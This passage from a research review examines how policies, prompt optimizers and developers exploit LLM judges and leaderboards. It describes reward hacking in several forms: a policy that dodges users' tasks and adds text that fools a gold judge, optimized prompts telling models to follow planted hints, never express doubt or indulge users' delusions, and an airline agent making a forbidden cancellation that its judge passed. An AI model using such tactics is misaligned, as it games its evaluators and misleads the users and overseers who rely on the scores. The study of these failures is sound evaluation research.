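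Liu, Harrington and colleagues found more blatant examples. One rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The policy generated an argument that overriding it could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96. The two judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter of the 25,600 training answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases.

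These errors reward a policy for touching on many topics without getting any of them quite right. Under the weak judge, the policy's medical answers became 4.1 times as long. A filter for the gibberish or empty answers that Lyu and colleagues studied would not catch these longer answers.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no second judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measure how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in view:

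gap = average per token of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric)].

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or about −0.22. A gap of zero would mean that the policy is as likely to produce the same text without the rubric as with it.

The answers written with the rubric in view are a useful target because the panel scores them much higher. In the medical run with the weak judge, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. As long as the policy is learning to meet the rubrics, its ordinary answers become more like the target and the gap shrinks. Once the policy is mainly learning what the judge wrongly accepts, the gap should stop shrinking.

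The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then flatten can easily have a high correlation, so comparing where they peak is a stricter test. The gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run. For the medical policies trained with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while stopping at the peak of the training judge's score would have lost 0.45% to 1.81%. Even the larger loss was fairly small because the panel's score fell only slightly after its peak in these runs.

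The signal also relies on the assumption that following the rubric makes an answer good. If the rubric is flawed, the gap can keep shrinking while the answers get worse by some other standard.

### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

That seems to have happened in the medical run with the strong judge. The gap kept shrinking until the end of the run, and the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare the answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

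The trained policy's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02, and its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, a better training judge, cut the decline in overall quality by more than half, but the untrained model still won in both subjects when answers were judged without the rubric.

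Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. In their data, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and only 8.6% went to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

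Factual correctness may have fallen mainly because longer answers make more claims. When the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers contained more claims and more false ones, but the proportion that were false hardly changed. A reader who wants a thorough answer could reasonably prefer the longer one, though not a patient who acts on one of the additional errors.

The judges without a rubric were also told to score conciseness, as one of five qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The 78.4% therefore partly reflects a second standard that favors the untrained model's style. Nobody asked doctors which answers they preferred, so the experiment doesn't show which standard is closer to what patients need.

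The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight penalizes unwanted content. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner under both methods, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation based on missing penalties, but HealthBench also differs in its prompts and in having rubrics written by people.

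In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with another training judge. After training on medical rubrics, their policy beat the untrained model in only 10.6% of comparisons on similar prompts and 22.1% on HealthBench. Rubric coverage rose quickly and then leveled off, while the win rate kept falling. When they also rewarded answers for being accurate and free of unnecessary content, the win rates were 68.0% and 74.1%, with similar coverage. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, so the two studies share any bias in those instructions.

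In this case, the problem was visible in a judged win rate but not in the rubric score. The win rate was informative partly because nobody was training on it. If a developer had trained on verdicts from judges that had no rubric, the policy could have learned to exploit those judges too.

The length limit can affect whether longer answers count as progress. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a small model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On HealthBench, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it scored 0.322, while the untrained model scored 0.257. In a smaller test with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, 97% of the trained model's answers reached the limit, and it scored 0.208, while the untrained model scored 0.266.

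### A gold judge that was deceived

The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment exposed the weak judge's errors, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the gold judge exposed nothing.

The design follows that of Gao and colleagues, with language models in place of reward models. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers to general user requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

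The policies exploited every judge that scored without reasoning, at sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The training judge's score usually rose to the maximum, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's score peaked higher and started to fall later. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge stopped the policies from exploiting the 14-billion-parameter judge.

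Policies trained with the larger reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers didn't predict this difference. The table shows that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
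|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | rises |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | rises |

Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and found that it had learned to consistently avoid the user's task and add text that led judges to score the non-answer highly. The steep rise in the gold score was therefore a sign of failure, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest gold score would have meant choosing a policy that no longer did what users asked. A developer looking only at scores would have missed this and concluded that judges should reason, and that imitating a stronger judge's reasoning makes them safe to train against.

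The gold judge already had instructions to look for outputs crafted to win a high score. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular behavior, and the judge still missed it.

The behavior also worked on a judge that played no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard, includes 250 creative writing prompts. On these prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy won 89.6% of comparisons with the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, after the benchmark's correction for style. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%, and a 70-billion-parameter model based on the same Llama generation scored 36.4%. On the benchmark's 500 hard prompts, which mostly cover technical subjects and use a different baseline, the policy scored 39.1%.

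Training with a judge that compared pairs of answers produced a policy that scored even higher. With the style correction, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%. As with the constant answer on AlpacaEval, the correction left most of the false gain in place.

This result shows what can happen, but not how often it happens. The two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge, or with judges that had learned to reason without imitation, lost quality in a way that the gold judge could detect. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without special training produced only a small gain in gold score. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B date from 2025, and newer judges might reject these outputs.

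### Why agreement between judges proves little

In the Llama experiment, the gold judge's score rose along with the training judge's, so a developer relying on the gold judge would have counted the whole gain as improvement and found no point where the training judge's score separated from real quality.

If the training judge's score rises while a stronger judge's score falls, at least one of them is wrong about the new answers, and the developer has good reason to investigate. If both scores rise, the answers may be better, or both judges may be making the same mistake.

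The gold judge's accuracy matters less here than how much its errors overlap with the training judge's. Suppose the training judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers, the gold judge wrongly accepts 10%, and both accept 8%. If training amplifies one of the training judge's errors at random, there is a 40% chance that the gold judge makes the same error, in which case the gold score would rise along with the reward.

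Training a judge on the gold judge's reasoning probably increases the overlap in their weaknesses. The trained judge is likely to pick up the gold judge's blind spots along with its skill, and a policy that exploits those blind spots in one will exploit them in the other. Consistent with this, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the deception of the gold judge depended on this kind of training. But imitation can't fully explain the overlap, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had supplied none of the training data. Judges from different sources must share some weaknesses, as they did in Zhou's experiments.

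A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes, so a unanimous verdict from three judges is much weaker evidence than three independent verdicts. Gupta and Joshi also list exploitation of the gold judge itself as an open problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts, but on ordinary answers from older GPT-4 models. Liu, Yu and colleagues' judges also performed well on ordinary answers.

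Agreement is least informative when the same model trains and evaluates the policy. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several judges on the same medical rubrics. They had GPT-4o-mini grade the resulting HealthBench answers, then had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different developer, grade the same answers.

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
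| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |

The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges tied when GPT-4o-mini scored them, but the DeepSeek-trained policy led by more than 2 points when GLM scored them. The two policies trained with GPT judges lost the most. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so a bias toward the training judge's own family can appear early. The drop of 3 to 5 points is modest compared with the result of the Llama experiment.

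### Gains that are harder to explain away

Training with a strong judge has produced improvements that are hard to explain as exploitation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the training judge's score and the panel's score rose together, and the HealthBench score rose by 0.10 on rubrics written by physicians. The training judge's reasoning didn't come from the panel, and the researchers saw no sudden jump like the one that preceded the Llama policy's success. They also checked the answers' facts and length, and the answers were still recognizable attempts to help the user. The policy probably learned to cover more of what doctors consider important while becoming less concise and somewhat less accurate.

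*QUBRIC*, a 2026 study of rubric-based training, reports that a judge with 32 billion parameters was competitive with one of 235 billion and with Anthropic's Sonnet. Training with Sonnet as the judge produced longer answers, which more often ran into the length limit. The paper's explanation is that a judge's general capability matters less than its ability to apply a given rubric reliably and distinguish between answers. Another Sonnet model did the evaluation, so this finding too depends on a model's judgment.

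An experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review gives a rough idea of how accurate a judge has to be. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge also agreed with the panel 92% of the time, but their weak judge, which agreed 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, still produced some improvement, as judged by the panel. The non-reasoning judges in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study failed even though they agreed closely with the gold judge.

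The best evidence of real improvement comes from human evaluation. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge used rubrics that were extracted from published papers and hidden from the model being trained. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of research goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria.

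This judge was no more capable than the initial policy, so its strength can't explain the result. The training setup probably helped. A strict length limit on the final plan removed the easiest way to raise the score, which is to write a longer plan. A criterion also counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, which covered faults such as vagueness and overlooked flaws. The reward therefore included some of the penalties that were rare in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics.

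The model still learned to exploit the frozen judge in this experiment. After about step 120, the frozen judge's score kept rising while a stronger judge's score diverged from it. The experts' votes show that the trained model was still better than the original, at least for machine-learning plans. For medicine and other sciences, Goel and colleagues report relative gains of 12% to 22%, but those figures come from a jury of frontier models.

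## Agents that optimize without retraining

With its weights fixed, an agent can still raise its judged score by choosing among several outputs, revising a draft or rewriting its own instructions. Ren and colleagues describe changes to an agent's prompts, memory and tools as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. Developers can therefore run such loops often and with few resources, and each loop exploits whatever errors its judge makes.

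### Choosing among samples

In best-of-n, each unit of optimization is one more sample for the same prompt. The judge has to pick the best of a few answers to one question, and it can do this poorly even if it agrees well with a gold measure over a whole dataset.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, each with a reference quality score. GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a 0.47 correlation with the reference scores across the whole dataset, which is often enough to convince teams that a judge is safe to optimize against. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

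The two figures differ because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from all of them. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's scores. When all four answers to a hard question are weak, scoring them all low improves the judge's overall correlation but doesn't help it choose among them.

Landesberg measures how useful the judge's choices are by the share of the attainable gain that they recover:

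recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks).

Suppose the four answers to each prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random picks average 0.74, so a judge whose picks average 0.78 recovers about a quarter of the attainable gain. As a judge, GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the attainable gain. It used only about 20 different ratings and rated both answers the same in 67% of comparisons, which often left the final choice to chance.

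If quality and the judge's scores follow a normal distribution and there are no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation for any number of samples. Five judges that Landesberg tested on a smaller set of 500 prompts came close to this equality.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
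| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation also depends on how easy the test is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer for each prompt in the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four.

Asking the judge to choose between two answers removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 tied 59.8% of the time when it rated the answers separately and 3.9% of the time when it compared them directly. Recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, partly because of 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately bad answer. But with four answers per prompt and every pair compared, direct comparison did worse than separate ratings. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for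 GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Developers therefore need to test the method with the number of answers per prompt they plan to use.

Most of the answers in the main test came from different models or different instructions, whereas best-of-n normally draws all its samples from one system. In a pilot that used samples from one system, GPT-4.1-mini recovered only 2.2% of the attainable gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

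A judge can have low recovery without being exploited. If it rates most answers as tied, choosing among them raises neither true quality nor the judged score by much. Exploitation requires errors that favor some answers over others, as in Zhou's best-of-16 test on coding problems. Landesberg measured how much selection improved quality, but not how far the judge overrated the answers it picked.

### Revising a draft

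In a revision loop, one unit of optimization is a round of feedback and rewriting. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran five such rounds on each of 23 college application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, revised the essays and scored them on a rubric for grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human annotators with humanities backgrounds also scored each draft on the same rubric, and no annotator saw two drafts from the same loop.

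With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar. On the other parts of the rubric, human scores either stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few, so the judge's scores may have separated from real quality after only one or two revisions. GPT-4 also rated its essays higher than humans did, but by a smaller margin, and the human scores were rising again in the later rounds.

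The inflated scores seem to have come more from the shared conversation than from the essays. When another copy of GPT-3.5 scored the same drafts without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to human scores. In Zhou's training experiment, by contrast, the answers themselves misled an unmodified copy of the judge.

The gap between judge and humans was no longer statistically significant when the judge and the author saw different amounts of history, even if the judge saw three earlier rounds and the author saw one. This seems to weaken the explanation that the judge rewards the author for following its advice. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both to misread the rubric in the same way. Both models date from 2023, and there seems to be no comparable test of newer ones with human raters.

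### Rewriting the instructions

Self-modifying programs had trouble with evaluation long before language models. EURISKO, an AI program from the early 1980s, could modify its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Modern prompt rewriting usually uses a score in place of that user's judgment.

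Prompt rewriting can be measured in proposed prompts or in scored attempts at a task. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used GEPA, the prompt rewriter from Agrawal and colleagues, with a budget of 1,000 attempts per run. GEPA tried the current prompt and the proposed one on the same 10 tasks and, if the new prompt scored higher, tested it on 50 more. A rejected proposal therefore used about 20 attempts and an accepted one about 70, so a run could consider a few dozen prompts at most.

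The prompts gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model instructions for three tasks whose rewards had known flaws. In a multiple-choice quiz, half the questions included a hint toward a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint. In conversations about delusional ideas, the reward favored agreeing with users who trusted AI, but not with skeptical users. In a word puzzle, the model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticize its own solution. GPT-5-mini graded the solution but also read the criticism, so the model could lose points by admitting a weakness.

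| Task | Reward being optimized | True reward | Share of answers using the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with hints hidden in metadata | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word puzzle | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The table shows the highest-scoring prompt for each task, and its last column counts only questions where the exploit was possible. On the quiz, a model that follows every hint can get a true reward of at most 0.50, so 0.39 means it answered about 78% of the other questions correctly. The two rewards are harder to compare on the puzzle because half of the true reward is for honest self-criticism, which the optimized reward didn't count.

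Anyone reading these prompts can see the exploit. The quiz prompt told the model to look for an answer in the metadata and use it. The puzzle prompt told it to call every link valid and never to "express doubt about your own answer". Biddulph and Carroll also had a language model check whether each prompt described the exploit, and compared the results with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. Among systems that exploited the reward often, the prompts described the exploit more consistently than the reasoning did. When another model removed the exploit instructions from the prompts, the optimized reward generally fell and the true reward rose.

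The exploits were simple enough to carry out without step-by-step reasoning, so the trained models had no need to write them down, which made the comparison harder for those models. A few prompts also led to exploitation without describing it. Even a clear instruction can have effects that readers don't expect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that one added line can change a model's behavior substantially, while a long addition may do little.

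### A case report from production

In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, the researchers knew the flaws beforehand, whereas Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes flaws discovered while prompt-rewriting loops ran in production for several months, mostly reviewing contracts. One judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a contract problem matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of terms the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying problems.

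Each test set that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases, so the 23.1% must be 3 out of 13. A rate of 80.0% is impossible with 13 cases, so the two rates must cover different numbers of cases. Wahi reports single runs of a private system, which show that this kind of exploitation happens in practice but not how often.

Another loop rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimizer once replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then no longer contained ratings, so the evaluation program silently entered a 3 each time. Because human ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the empty rubric as the best version. The flaw was in the program around the judge, so testing the judge alone would have missed it.

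Tuning a judge on a small sample can also make it look more accurate than it is. With one set of instructions, a judge matched the reference ratings exactly for 80% of the 15 code directories used in tuning, but for only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include the original 15, as they appear to, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Engineers had rated the 15, while a model calibrated to their ratings had labeled the other 39, so the different source of labels may explain part of the drop.

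Wahi also had a language model review proposed prompt changes before the system tried them. Six changes passed this review but lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer saw the full text of each change but could not predict its effect. Wahi now gives rule-based checks and frozen test sets more authority than the reviewer.

### Speed compared with training

Prompt rewriting probably needs fewer scored answers than training does to exploit a judge. Biddulph and Carroll found that reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls to converge as the prompt optimizer GEPA. This makes sense because reinforcement learning has to sample an exploit repeatedly and gradually make it more likely, while a model that rewrites prompts can infer the exploit from a few scored examples and state it as a rule for all future inputs.

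The conditions favored GEPA, though. The optimizer models seemed to avoid suggesting exploits, so most runs included explicit instructions to suggest them. On the quiz, these instructions raised the final reward by 0.06. The estimated gains on the other two tasks were similar but too uncertain to confirm. For the prompts in the table, the optimizer could also see answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same reward. Ordinary prompt rewriting might take longer to find these exploits.

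A method can start exploiting a judge before it converges. Wang's small policies began to fool their judges within a few thousand sampled answers, so training can also start exploiting a judge quickly. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, training also earned a higher reward than any prompt on two of the three tasks.

Best-of-n selection has no learning phase, so it can exploit a judge from the first prompt, and sixteen samples were enough to do so in Zhou's coding test. But it can only return outputs the model already produces, and it has to find the exploit again for each prompt. Revision may be even faster, since human and judge scores diverged within five rounds in Pan and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiment. Much of that effect disappeared, however, when the judge didn't see the conversation.

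Nobody appears to have run all these methods against one judge, on the same tasks, with a gold measure at every step. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues that no general ranking is possible, because a method's vulnerability depends on which outputs it can reach and where the judge makes errors. Its numerical example compares methods on made-up distributions, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't show which method usually separates judged win rate from real quality faster.

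### Agents that use tools

The judges in these experiments mostly evaluate text. An agent with tools can also cancel a flight or change a customer's order, and the judge must then decide whether the action was right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied this with τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and can change a company's database. Im ran 2,160 episodes and had GPT-4.1-mini judge each one twice from its transcript. The benchmark's own outcome check compared the final database and any required actions with a correct reference.

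The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the outcome check in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the outcome check failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the check passed. The judged pass rate was about 96%, compared with 53% by the outcome check. Running the judge again could hardly have revealed the problem, because its errors were consistent.

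Im also had two annotators label 120 episodes. Estimated agreement with their final labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly was 82% for the outcome check and 58% for the judge. The outcome check was therefore an imperfect gold measure, but much better than the judge.

In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode. The judge passed all 11 episodes in which the annotators found forbidden changes like this one.

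The judge could see the cancellation in the agent's tool calls. But a transcript doesn't show what the database should look like at the end, and a forbidden cancellation can look just like a completed request. To tell them apart, the judge has to apply the policy to the details of the booking. If it saw only the messages, it would also have to rely on the agent's account of what it had done.

Missing information doesn't fully explain the failure. GPT-4.1-mini still passed all 11 forbidden changes when Im gave it the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but also rejected most of the correct episodes. Policy compliance was hard for people to judge too. The annotators agreed on it in only 74% of episodes, even after meeting to align their criteria.

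Im's results suggest that this judge would be a poor optimization target, though the study didn't optimize an agent against it and so doesn't measure exploitation. The judge accepted 98.5% of good episodes and 92.3% of bad ones, a Youden's J of only 0.06, so its verdicts would give an optimizer almost no information about which behavior to keep. The judged pass rate could rise by only about four more points, whether or not the agent improved.

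Judges of tool-using agents can do much better when they answer narrower questions. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday computer tasks, the judge marks short statements about an agent's work true or false. It agreed with the human consensus on 89.9% of 278 decisions. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports 96% agreement for a GPT-5.5 judge that runs inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and checks other agents' work against detailed rubrics. Both judges were also newer or better equipped than Im's main judge, so the narrower questions may not explain the whole difference.

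A judge that agrees with annotators on most single decisions still makes errors that an agent can find by retrying. The *ShellBench* judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that annotators had failed, or about 16%. If an agent could retry until the judge accepted its work, and the judge's errors were independent, four bad attempts would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one pass.

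## Evidence from public leaderboards and shared evaluations

Developers can retry too, by submitting several versions of a model to a public leaderboard and publishing only the best score. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which uses a Bradley–Terry fit to turn visitors' votes between anonymous models into Elo ratings. These ratings come from people rather than a model judge, but dozens of developers have competed for the votes since 2023.

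Leaderboard records can show that developers select and tune models for a score in practice, and roughly how much this changes the ratings. They can't cleanly separate exploitation of the scoring from real improvement. Wang and Zhou could repeat their training with an answer key as the reward, but nobody outside a company can retrain its commercial model this way, and most visitors' questions have no answer key.

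### Picking the best of several submissions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about 2 million comparisons. It found that Meta tested 27 unreleased models and Google tested 10 under anonymous labels between January and March 2025. Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4. The developers didn't have to publish these models' scores, so they could test many and release the one that did best.

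Submitting several variants of a model and publishing only the best score inflates that score, even if the variants are identical. Suppose a developer submits 10 copies of one model, and each receives 1,000 votes against equally good opponents. Each copy should win 50% of the time, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 Elo points. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best copy's rating will be about 17 points too high on average.

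| Identical variants | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied publicly that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from the noise. With intervals this wide, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average.

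The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but elsewhere they report about 50 points from testing 20. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures must rest on different assumptions. They imply that the variants' scores had standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary and put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table and would raise a 50% win rate to only 51.6%. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena's *FAQ* says the company earns money by selling evaluations to customers that include model developers.

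Arena also argues that the inflation disappears as new votes come in. If the best of the 10 copies keeps its original 1,000 votes and receives 3,000 more after release, its expected inflation falls from 17 points to about 4.

A gain that comes from real differences between variants persists as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that did well on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, a wider gap than noise alone would usually produce, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. That version may have been more accurate, or it may only have had a more appealing style.

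### Tuning for the voters

Developers can also train a model on what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. To measure the effect of training on such data, they fine-tuned a model several times with the same training budget but different shares of Arena conversations. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits on other tasks.

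Arena fairly rejected this experiment as evidence about its own leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses a model judge instead of human voters. The model judge makes the experiment more relevant to judged win rates. A developer could more than double a judged win rate by training on conversations from the site that supplied the test prompts. Some of that gain may be real skill at answering such requests, but it is impossible to tell how much without a separate gold measure on the same prompts.

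The best-known dispute over tuning concerns Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. An experimental version reached second place on the leaderboard, but according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, it was optimized for conversation and was not the model that people could download. Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", but the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard model ranked 32nd when the operators tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also cautioned that the differences between models' scores are often marginal.

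The drop from 2nd to 32nd doesn't measure exploitation. If the leaderboard is meant to show which answers people prefer, the experimental version deserved its rank, because voters did prefer its answers. Arena takes roughly this view of pre-release testing in general, and says it is good when such testing helps developers optimize for the preferences of millions of people. But the rank could have misled someone who wanted a model for writing code or checking facts, and even someone who shared the voters' taste would have downloaded a different model from the one the voters chose.

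### What style control changed

In 2024, the operators began to estimate how much of a model's rating came from the style of its answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each z compares the two answers on one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each γ measures how much voters reward that feature. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length of both answers. A 520-token answer counts as only slightly longer than a 500-token one (20/1,020, or 0.02), while a 40-token answer counts as much longer than a 20-token one (20/60, or 0.33).

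Length had by far the largest effect. With all four features controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Small models had apparently ranked near much larger ones partly because they wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers.

Arena later added emojis and tone to its style controls, using a Gemini model to classify each answer's tone. With these controls, the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. That lead is several times the inflation from picking the best of 10 identical variants, and new votes from the same kind of voters wouldn't remove it.

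Like AlpacaEval's length correction, these adjustments can attribute real quality to style. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better. Better models may also give cheerful answers more often. A fall in rank after style control is a reason to look more closely at a model, but the number of places lost doesn't show how much of its original score was undeserved.

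### Rules and rankings in late 2026

Arena still lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time, but the current rules include neither measure.

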